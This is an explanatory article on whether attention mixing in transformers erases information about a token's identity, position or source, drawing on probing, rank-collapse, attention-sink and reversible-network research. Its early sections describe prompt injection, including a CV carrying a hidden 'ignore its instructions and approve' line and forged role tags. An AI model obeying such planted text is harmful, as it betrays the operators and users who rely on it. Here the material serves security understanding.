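# Does representational mixing in transformers destroy information about input origin?

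## What does a transformer mix, and what would it mean to lose a token's origin?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items, such as the pieces of a text, into a sequence of vectors, and refines those vectors layer by layer by letting each position take in information from others. The design dates from 2017 and underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. After a few layers, the vector at the position of the word "file" depends on other words in the text as well as on "file" itself. Whether the origin of that information can still be recovered from such a vector matters for understanding how these models work. It also matters for security, because an assistant receives its operator's instructions, its user's requests and the web pages it has fetched as one unbroken sequence, and how it should treat a sentence depends on who supplied it.

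### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding table assigns each token a vector. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two openly released models of typical size. Both have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers, and the smaller model has 24 layers while the larger has 36.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The value of that vector after a given layer is the position's hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as

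h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the state just after the attention step. Unrolled over all layers, the hidden state is the original embedding plus everything that later components have added. No step overwrites the embedding, but a sum carries no list of its terms, and later additions can cancel the embedding or swamp it.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention head (a layer has many, working in parallel) computes three vectors from every position's state: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position t and the key at position t′ sets a weight A(t,t′), and in the standard design the weights for each t are positive and sum to one. The head then adds to the state at t the vector

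W_O · Σ_t′ A(t,t′) · v_t′,

a weighted sum of value vectors, which the matrix W_O maps back to the width of the stream. This addition is what "mixing" means here. It is narrower than a wholesale copy. In the gpt-oss models each position offers eight value vectors of 64 numbers per layer, so its neighbours receive at most 512 numbers derived from its 2,880.

Models that generate text from left to right also apply a causal mask, which sets the weight of every later position to zero. The state at the first position therefore contains information only from its own token, while the state at the last position can draw on the entire prompt. BERT, an older model used in many early measurements of mixing, has no such mask, so every position can draw on every other.

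The rest of the layer works on one position at a time. The feed-forward step (the MLP in the formula) applies the same nonlinear function, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, to each state separately. It can transform what attention has brought in from other positions, but it can't bring in anything more. Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, so a vector and twice that vector give the same result. gpt-oss normalizes only the copy that enters each attention or feed-forward block, so the vector in the stream keeps its length.

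A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a transformer has to encode word order separately. BERT adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer. The gpt-oss models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In these models, order affects the attention weights, but the starting vector for "file" is the same at position 3 as at position 300.

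### Role tags and prompt injection

A chat model's input must mark where one speaker stops and another begins. The chat template adds these marks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the template as code that turns a list of messages, each with a role, into a single sequence of tokens. The boundaries are marked by role tags made of special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content.

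Early formats had no special tokens. Anthropic put the word "human:" before the user's text. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives the reason for abandoning this practice. The marker consists of common words, which a model may struggle to tell from the same words in ordinary use. Special tokens never occur in the pretraining text, but they protect a boundary only if the application stops untrusted text from producing them. Otherwise, an outsider could write a closing tag.

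Templates differ in which roles they can express. The gpt-oss format ranks five roles for resolving conflicts, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The template for Google's Gemma 2 has no system role (*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, 2026), so its tags cannot mark text as coming from the system prompt.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from a trusted one. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This is an indirect injection because the candidate never interacts with the system directly. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP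 again ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

David C attributes the problem to models having no inherent distinction between data and instructions, only a next token to predict. That is right about enforcement, because nothing in the attention formula stops a tool's text from influencing the answer as a user's text does. But it leaves open whether the hidden states still record the difference.

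### Three kinds of origin, four questions

The origin of a piece of content can mean which token it was, which position it stood at, or which source supplied it. The third is the one that matters for prompt injection. A token's identity is in its hidden state from the start, and mixing can only make it harder to recover. But "delete" has the same embedding whether a user typed it or a web page contained it, and in a standard chat template only the neighbouring tags differ. With a causal mask, only the opening tag can affect the word, because the closing tag comes later. Information about the source therefore reaches the word through mixing. Without attention, the hidden state at "delete" would still identify the token perfectly but would contain no information about who wrote it.

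A tag also gives only a token's declared source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) defines a token's role by the tags around it. This is sensible for an experiment, but when a user pastes in a web page, the user tags contain words the user didn't write.

For any of these kinds of origin, "is it lost?" can mean four things:

1. Was the origin encoded in the input at all?
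2. If so, does the hidden state still determine it, so that no two origins lead to the same state?
3. Can a given reader, with limited computing power and training data, extract it?
4. Does the model act on it?

A yes to one does not give a yes to the next. Two small examples show how the answers come apart.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1) and sat = (1, 1), and a state is 0.7 times one embedding plus 0.3 times a second, possibly the same one. The nine ordered pairs give nine different points. For example, only 0.7 cat plus 0.3 dog gives (0.7, 0.3). Despite the mixing, a reader with a table of the nine sums can recover both tokens and which had the larger share. The margin, which is the distance between the closest two points, is 0.3, so a reader who picks the nearest point can tolerate any error below 0.15.

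The tokens and their order can be recovered only if the sums are distinct. With equal weights, cat–dog and dog–cat both give (0.5, 0.5), so the state determines the pair of tokens but not their order. If we keep the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 but add a fourth token at (7/3, −4/3), then 0.7 of dog plus 0.3 of the new token is also (0.7, 0.3), and the state no longer determines even the tokens. A vocabulary the size of gpt-oss's gives some 40 billion ordered pairs, but their sums lie in 2,880 dimensions, where there is far more room for them to be distinct. Real attention weights also vary with the input, so we can't draw conclusions about trained models from this toy example. It does show that strong mixing and losing a token's origin are different things. Injectivity theorems, which concern maps that never send two inputs to the same output, address the corresponding question for whole prompts.

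In the other example, the origin is lost before the first layer mixes anything, when the application assembles the prompt. The prompt contains the words "delete the file". In one case a user typed them; in the other an agent found them on a web page, and the application pasted them into the prompt without tags. If everything else is the same, the two token sequences are identical, and so are the hidden states at every depth, because each layer computes a fixed function of the layer below. No probe, further training or different architecture can separate the two cases using the same tokens.

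### What processing can do to information

The general principle behind the web-page example is the data-processing inequality. In the form that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it, for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the source of a passage, X the token sequence and t(X) the hidden states at all positions after some layer. Those states cannot contain more about the source than the tokens did, and each further layer can only preserve the amount or reduce it.

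The inequality sets an upper limit on the information about origin that the states can carry, but it doesn't give a rate of loss. Where the map is injective, nothing is lost at any depth. The inequality also applies to the states at all positions taken together. The state at a single position can gain information with depth because attention brings it in from other positions, which is how the state at "delete" can come to carry information about its tag. An upper limit above zero doesn't guarantee security. User messages and web pages tend to be worded differently, so even untagged text carries statistical evidence of its source, but an attacker can choose wording that imitates a user's.

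Mutual information also ignores effort. Xu and colleagues point out that an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text does, although nobody without the key can make use of it. They therefore define usable information relative to a family V of permitted readers:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true value of Y) that any reader in V can achieve from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity with no input. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X) equals ordinary mutual information.

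Suppose a state has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the role is "user" when the signs agree and "tool" when they differ. The state fully determines the role, so it carries one bit of information about it. But the best probability a linear classifier can give is fifty-fifty in every case, so the information it can use is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates, the product gives the role directly, and the usable information rises to one bit. Xu and colleagues describe such gains as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a better description, which is that processing only makes existing information easier to use. So if a token's origin becomes easier or harder to read at deeper layers, that does not show that a layer added or destroyed information about it.

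### What probes can establish

Most evidence about hidden states comes from linear probes, simple classifiers of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b). Researchers run a trained model on labelled text, collect the hidden states h, and fit W and b to predict the label. They commonly take a high score to mean that the information is present and extractable, and a low score to mean that it is absent or unusable (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*), but either conclusion can be wrong.

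A high score may reflect the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. They trained probes to label parts of speech, and also on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorizing words. They call the gap between a probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success is much weaker evidence about how the model represents grammar.

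The control score is useful for studying origin, although some experiments treat it as a nuisance to subtract. To give a word its random label, a probe must first recognize the word from its hidden state, so a high control score is evidence that token identity is readable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) relies on the same point when it questions the assumption that a probe gets no help from the representation when labels are random. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an "origin control" that assigns one random label to each position, so a probe can succeed only by identifying where in the chain of reasoning a state came from.

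Labels can also correlate with other features of the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that told deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart with 100% accuracy. After they removed the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the response length from the states, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Their title somewhat overstates the result. Each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the dataset's identity necessarily removed the label too. The experiment doesn't rule out a real difference between reasoning types, but it does show that the perfect score was no evidence for one. Role probes have the same problem, because in ordinary conversations text in user tags also reads like a user's. Ye and colleagues avoid it in training by wrapping identical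 passages in each of five role tags.

Even after a clear success, the model may not use the information the probe found. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task. A probe can also fail when the information is present. A linear probe would miss the role in the two-coordinate example, though the model's nonlinear layers could easily read it, and a probe at one position misses information stored at another.

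To learn what a model acts on, researchers have to change the state and watch the output. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, takes the direction w that a probe has found and removes it from the state:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w.

If the model then performs worse on a task, the removed component mattered for that task, provided the deletion did not damage other information. If performance stays the same, the model may not have been using that information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

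## How much does attention blend tokens together?

Researchers measure mixing by estimating how much of the hidden state at a position comes from the token there and how much comes from other tokens. In BERT, attention weights alone overstate the mixing. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) reports that a position gives 97.1% of its attention to other positions on average, but that the share of those positions falls to 18.8% when everything that happens in the attention step is counted.

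### Why attention weights mislead

An attention weight does not reflect the size of the value vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the sum than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. The weights also leave out the residual connection, which adds the position's previous state unchanged to the attention output, and the normalization that BERT applies to the result.

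Kobayashi and colleagues split the output of the attention step exactly into one vector per input position. They then define the mixing ratio at position i as

r_i = ‖c_i‖ / (‖c_i‖ + ‖s_i‖),

where c_i is the sum of the vectors that come from other positions and s_i is the vector that comes from position i itself. They computed it on 992 Wikipedia extracts for BERT and for RoBERTa, a close relative, and compared it with cruder measures:

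| What the measure counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, by vector length | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, residual and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of the drop comes from the residual connection, because the vectors it carries are much longer than those attention produces. The ratio varies widely around the averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. Shallower models mix more per layer, with a ratio of 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest. All these figures describe a single attention step and leave out the feed-forward step.

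Attention weights aren't a reliable record of which positions a head drew on. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove that infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output once a text is sufficiently longer than the width of a head's value vectors. In BERT, where the width is 64, this happens from 66 tokens on. They subtract the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum and call the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks strongly at the separator token, but this peak is absent from effective attention, so it had no influence on the output.

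### Token identity in BERT

The mixing ratio describes one layer at a time. To follow a token through the whole stack, Brunner and colleagues introduced hidden token attribution, which measures how strongly the state e_j at position j reacts to a small change in each input embedding x_i:

c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖.

The input tokens' shares of a position's representation add up to one. After BERT's first layer, the median share of a position's own token is 30.6%. It falls to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the twelfth and last layer. In the first three layers, a position's own token is always the largest single contributor. Another token contributes more at 18% of positions by layer 6, and at 30% in the last two layers. Most of the contribution from other tokens comes from nearby ones, and the nearest neighbours contribute the most at every layer.

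A token's own share of 30.6% after one layer and a mixing ratio below 20% seem to conflict, partly because the two measures combine contributions differently. Hidden token attribution adds up the lengths of the individual contributions, while the mixing ratio uses the length of their sum, in which they can partly cancel. Suppose a position's own token contributes a vector of length 1 and 57 neighbours each contribute a vector of length 0.04, all at right angles to each other. The neighbours' lengths add up to 2.28, which leaves the token itself a share of 30%. But the sum of their vectors has a length of 0.30, which gives a mixing ratio of 23%. The amount of mixing therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure determines whether the token can be recovered.

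Brunner and colleagues separately tested whether input tokens could be recovered from hidden states. They ran 408 sentence pairs (21,723 tokens) through BERT and trained a map from the hidden states back to the input embeddings. A token counted as identified if the mapped state was closer to its own input embedding than to any other in the same text. Without a trained map, the states stayed close to their embeddings up to about layer 4, and then the identification rate fell steadily. With a trained linear map, the rate was still 93% at the last layer.

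As in the toy example with cat and dog, most tokens were still recoverable despite strong mixing. At the last layer, another token contributes more than the original at 30% of positions, but the lookup fails at only 7%. So at no fewer than 23% of positions, the lookup finds the right token even though another contributed more.

The test was fairly easy, however. The candidates were only the tokens of one short text, 58 on average, rather than BERT's whole vocabulary. The input embeddings also included the position vectors, so a token could be identified partly by its position. The
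 way identity is encoded also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, whereas a map trained on layer 12 worked well on all the earlier layers. A map trained on the wrong layer can therefore fail to identify a token even when the information is still there.

### Measurements on decoder-only models

BERT is small by current standards and has no causal mask. Studies of newer decoder-only models, which do have one, measure different quantities, so their figures can't be compared with BERT's percentages.

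Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Their mixing score is the average entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a position spreads its attention widely. It stays above 0.7 in the early layers and then drops sharply. They divide the network into three phases: broad mixing in roughly the first 20% of layers (in some models only the first layer), little mixing up to about 85%, and selective, mostly local attention at the end. However, the score shares the weaknesses of the raw attention weights it is built from, and a low score doesn't prove that mixing has stopped, because a head that copies from one distant token also has low entropy. The better evidence for a halt is that attention in the middle layers goes mainly to the first token, which adds almost nothing.

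A measure that takes vector lengths into account gives a similar result. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares the length of each update with the length of the residual stream in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Relative to the residual stream, the updates are sizeable in the first half of the layers, drop sharply near the middle, and grow again only in the last few layers. The drop is largest for attention.

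They also skipped one layer at all positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured how the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly affected those later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The information that later tokens take from earlier ones therefore seems to be in place by mid-depth. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a token's state with an uninformative average mattered up to about the middle of the network and little after that. The main experiments used only ten mathematics problems, so the results may differ for other kinds of text.

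Mixing is also uneven across tokens. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Microscope* that articles, commas and other seemingly minor tokens carry a surprising amount of information about their context. Removing these tokens, even just the irrelevant ones, lowered scores on a general-knowledge test and a long-text test. A probe on content words alone could miss this contextual information.

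*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to claiming that information is lost outright. It estimates the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, using 262,144 texts. The entropy grows with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, which takes more tokens in deeper layers. The paper concludes that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. A single vector plausibly can't hold unlimited context, but a ceiling on total entropy doesn't show which information is lost, and information about the position's own token could well be kept.

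### Rank collapse

Theory gives a reason to expect much worse. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward steps. Let the rows of a matrix X be the states at all positions, and let res(X) be what is left after subtracting from every row the one vector that fits them all best. For L layers with one head each, they prove that

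‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4β/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L),

where β limits the size of the weight matrices and d is the width of the queries and keys. If the term in brackets is 1 and the states start with a remainder of 0.5, the limit after three layers is 0.5 to the power of 27, less than a hundred-millionth.

The collapse is so fast because each layer's averaging makes the next layer's averaging more even. Attention weights vary between positions only to the extent that the states do, so as the states become more alike, every position weights the others in nearly the same way. With several heads, the bracketed term grows by a factor equal to the number of heads. The theorem guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and remainders, but Dong and colleagues saw it well beyond that range in their experiments.

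If every position held the same vector, no reader could tell which token was at which position. The shared vector could still differ between prompts, so rank collapse doesn't by itself make two prompts indistinguishable. The bound shrinks with depth but doesn't reach zero at any finite depth, though rounding can erase the small differences that remain between positions.

Residual connections can prevent this collapse because they let information skip a layer. Dong and colleagues write the network's output as a sum over paths, each of which passes through one head or none at every layer. In BERT-base, with 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 paths pass through exactly one head, and one path skips every head and delivers the original embedding unmixed. They prove that for infinitely many settings of the weights, the remainder never shrinks, however deep the network. The proof doesn't show that training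 finds such settings, but their measurements suggest it does. BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, showed no collapse on Wikipedia biographies, but all three collapsed quickly without residual connections.

The feed-forward step helps less. It can stretch the differences between states, which slows the collapse in the theorem but doesn't stop it. In the experiments, it made no visible difference on its own, although without residual connections it was receiving inputs unlike any from its training. Dong and colleagues argue that normalization plays no part, but later work by Wu and colleagues, cited by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, found that it can prevent the loss of rank.

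In trained models, the effects of attention and the feed-forward step can even be reversed. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the effective rank of the states, roughly the number of directions over which they spread, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the models' bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average and the feed-forward step lowered it by 6.6%, with the same signs in all six combinations of model and dataset. So we can't assume that attention blurs and feed-forward steps sharpen in real models. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns networks without residual connections.

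### Long prompts: over-squashing and representational collapse

Rank collapse concerns what happens as layers are added. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) examine how a longer prompt affects the last layer's representation at the last position, which the model uses to predict the next token.

"Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks" uses the term over-squashing for the loss of sensitivity to individual input tokens when much information has to pass into one vector. Its theorem gives an upper limit on how much a change in token i can change the final state. The limit is a sum over all the routes from token i to the last position, each weighted by the attention along it. With a causal mask, information only moves forward or stays in place, so early tokens have more routes. In a text of five tokens and a network of three layers,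 15 routes lead from the first token to the last position, and only one from the last token. A token with many routes may still have little influence, because the sum is only an upper limit and models can learn to favour recent tokens. The derivation also treats the attention weights as independent of the input and normalization as a constant factor.

In a copying test, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. The model began to answer "one" when the string reached around 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first. A hint to check carefully also improved the results, so in at least some of the failures the information can't have been irretrievably lost.

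Barbero and colleagues prove a stronger claim, called representational collapse. If a text's last token is repeated once more, the final states of the original and extended versions become arbitrarily close as the text grows. The proof requires the added token to be a repeat, because otherwise the residual connection would carry two different tokens forward and keep the states apart. It also requires the influence of position on attention to fade with distance. They acknowledge that this isn't always true for the rotary embeddings in most current models.

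A small calculation shows the mechanism. Let a sequence consist of a zero followed by n ones, and let the last position attend to all of them equally. The result is the average, n/(n+1). One more 1 makes it (n+1)/(n+2), and the difference is

(n+1)/(n+2) − n/(n+1) = 1/((n+1)(n+2)).

The gap between the averages for n and n + 1 ones is 1/6 at n = 1 and about 0.0001 at n = 100, where the averages are 0.990099 and 0.990196. In exact arithmetic the averages always differ, so a reader could calculate n from the average. But language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. Both averages then round to 253/256, or about 0.988, and a reader can't distinguish 100 ones from 101. The first such collision is between 18 and 19 ones. At n = 100 the rounded value is still below 1, so a reader can tell that the sequence contains a zero. When n is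 512 or more, the average rounds to exactly 1, and a reader can no longer tell that there was a zero.

This loss occurs only at the last position. The state at the first position still contains the zero, and a reader with access to all the states could count them. A real model also has thousands of coordinates and non-uniform attention, so whether different inputs ever produce exactly the same whole state is a separate question.

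Barbero and colleagues found something similar in Google's Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the ones in a string and compared its last-layer states for strings that differed by a single 1. At around 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision. The states also converged for strings of random digits, but much more slowly. When the task was to copy a string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. These results suggest that the collapse affects the count in long repetitive text more than the identity of tokens in ordinary prose.

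### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

If too much mixing is harmful, training should produce ways to limit it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention sinks are one such way. A sink is a token, usually the marker at the start of the sequence, that has little meaning but receives a large share of the attention. In Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to that marker.

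In one attention head of Gemma 7B, the marker had the shortest value vector. This head responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker, which adds almost nothing to the stream because its value vector is so short. A sink thus lets a head leave a position's state nearly unchanged, even though its attention weights must sum to one.

To test the effect on mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a short biography of Shakespeare and tracked how the change spread through Gemma 7B. With the marker in place, the change stayed fairly contained. Without it, attention became smoother and the change spread much further. This supports their account, but removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways. In small models that they trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sink but badly damaged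 the model, raising the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Similar damage could partly explain the wider spread in Gemma.

Their other evidence avoids this problem. If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in larger models and longer texts, where there is more mixing to limit. The share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention is 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In models of about 120 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens, sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer contexts. The models' validation losses were comparable.

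The main rival explanation for attention sinks doesn't depend on a danger of over-mixing. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, describe sinks as a side effect of softmax, the function that makes attention weights sum to one. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its weights must still sum to one, and placing them on an uninformative token does the least harm. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that attends mostly to a sink also mixes less. They differ on why models need heads to do this. The trend with context length fits both, because a longer text may cause more mixing but also contains more tokens that are irrelevant to a given head. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) mentions another explanation, that the model stores information at the sink and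 retrieves it later. Attention to a sink would then be a form of mixing.

Other work traces how sinks arise. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that the sink in Llama-2-7B appears around layer 2, where the norm of the first token's state suddenly becomes very large. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that the link is causal. When they removed the first feed-forward update at the beginning marker in Llama 3 8B, the marker's state kept an ordinary norm, and the share of heads with a sink fell from between 85% and 100% to zero. According to *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), the geometry of the states starts to change two or three layers before a sink forms, and altering that geometry alters the later sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks grow steadily stronger as head width increases from 8 to 128 dimensions.

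The same long vector explains why the entropy of the whole matrix of states drops almost to zero in the middle layers, which researchers call a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one sufficiently long row is enough to cause this drop. If the first of 100 states is a thousand times as long as each of the others, it accounts for at least 99.99% of the total squared length, and the entropy is tiny however different the other 99 states are. A compression valley is therefore not evidence that the states have lost information about which token is which.

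Experiments with gated attention show that transformers don't need sinks. A gate is a learned factor that scales a head's output and can shut it off, so the head no longer needs a sink to do nothing. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026), models with such gates had far weaker sinks than the standard transformer and no clear compression valley. This counts against Barbero and colleagues' suggestion that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training on long texts. The result fits their broader point that heads need some way to stop mixing, but it fits the softmax account equally well.

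## What do networks built to be invertible show?

Measures of mixing can't show whether a layer destroys information, but invertible networks are designed so that none of their layers do. Each layer's input can be computed from its output with a formula. Comparing these networks with ordinary ones shows whether a network has to discard part of its input to work well.

### The additive coupling block

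Most invertible designs split the state into two streams, x₁ and x₂, and update them in turn:

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

To undo the block, we subtract in the opposite order:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)
x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

Let x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2, F(v) = v² and G(v) = 2v. Then y₁ = 3 + 4 = 7 and y₂ = 2 + 14 = 16. Reversing the steps gives x₂ = 16 − 14 = 2 and then x₁ = 7 − 4 = 3.

F has no inverse, since 2 and −2 have the same square, but the reverse pass doesn't need one. It recovers x₂, then computes F(x₂) again and subtracts it. F and G can therefore be any functions, including large neural networks.

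An ordinary residual block, y = x + F(x), has no such guarantee. With the same F, the inputs 1 and −2 both give 2. We can't recover x by subtracting F(x) from y, because we would need x to compute F(x). An ordinary block can still preserve all the information in its input if x + F(x) is different for every x. The injectivity theorems address whether this holds for ordinary transformers.

### Image classifiers that keep their input

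Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, used coupling blocks to build RevNet, a network that needs less memory to train. Training requires the state after every layer, and ordinary networks store all of these states. RevNet recomputes them from the last layer backward, which takes a third to a half more computation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, RevNet misclassified 23.10% of the test images, compared with 23.01% for a ResNet (the standard residual network for images) of about the same size.

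RevNet isn't invertible from end to end, however. A few of its layers shrink the image and discard information, and their inputs have to stay in memory. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, removed this exception. Where RevNet shrinks the image, i-RevNet rearranges it, so that each block of four neighbouring pixels becomes four values at a single location. It discards nothing until the final step, which averages over the image and computes the 1,000 class scores. They compared two versions with the earlier networks:

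| Network | Invertible up to the final step | Parameters | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | no | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, wide | yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, compact | yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

A network can therefore perform well without its hidden layers discarding information about the input. But keeping all of that information may require more parameters. i-RevNet needed about seven times as many as ResNet to match its accuracy, and was two percentage points less accurate at a similar size. Jacobsen and colleagues tried few settings and expect further engineering to narrow the gap.

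They also trained simple classifiers on the states at each depth. Accuracy rose steadily with depth, much as it did in ResNet, although the states at every layer contained the same information about the image. In Xu and colleagues' terms, usable information about the class grew while mutual information stayed constant.

An invertible network can still be hard to invert in practice. The compact i-RevNet takes in 150,528 numbers per image, so its input can vary in that many independent directions. For a typical image, the 1,000 directions to which the final state is most sensitive account for 80% of its total squared sensitivity, and the top 10,000 account for 97%. Changes along most of the other directions barely affect the final state, so some quite different images produce nearly identical final states. Jacobsen and colleagues recovered ImageNet images with a relative error of about 3 in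 a million, using the exact inverse formula and an undisturbed state. Inverting a noisy copy of the state could produce a very different image.

### Reversible transformers

*Reformer* (2020) builds a transformer from coupling blocks, with attention as F and the feed-forward step as G:

Y₁ = X₁ + Attention(X₂)
Y₂ = X₂ + FeedForward(Y₁)

Here X₁ and X₂ contain the vectors at all positions. Suppose two positions hold 2 and 4 in the second stream, and attention adds their average, 3, to the first stream at both. You can't tell from the average alone which position held which number, or whether the numbers were 1 and 5. But the reverse pass recovers the 2 and the 4 from the second stream, computes the 3 again and subtracts it from the first stream. So a layer can mix positions equally and still be fully reversible.

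The reverse pass needs both streams at every position, so a reader that has the state at only one position can't use it. It returns only the original input, so it can't recover a source that the prompt never recorded.

Making Reformer reversible reduced its accuracy little or not at all. Its three-layer models of text and images had nearly the same learning curves as ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters. On English–German translation, the smaller reversible model scored 27.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the original transformer of that size scored 27.3. The comparison is imperfect because each of Reformer's two streams has the full width of the model, so its state is twice as wide as an ordinary transformer's.

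Results for image transformers are mixed. *Reversible Vision Transformers* (Mangalam, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports up to 15.5 times lower memory use at roughly the same accuracy. In *On Exact Bit-level Reversible Transformers Without Changing Architectures*, Zhang, Lewis and Kleijn (2024) tested this design on two sets of small images. It matched the ordinary transformer on one but scored lower on the other, at 86.2% against 88.2%.

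### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, use the states of two successive layers in place of two streams. In the simplest version, each new state is

p_(ℓ+1) = p_(ℓ−1) + 2h · f(p_ℓ),

where f is a whole transformer block and h a fixed step size. Anyone who has the last two states can compute f(p_ℓ), subtract it and step back one layer at a time. They trained a more general version of this from scratch and also converted existing models to it by fine-tuning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RevFFN*, adapted a Qwen model with two streams instead. The table compares these models with ordinary counterparts. The loss is the average surprise per token, so lower is better, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

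| Model | Measure | Reversible | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, from scratch (Gal and colleagues) | validation loss | 2.915 | 2.902 |
| GPT-2 large, from scratch (Gal and colleagues) | validation loss | 2.618 | 2.699 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, converted (Gal and colleagues) | MMLU | 49.0% | 50.4% |
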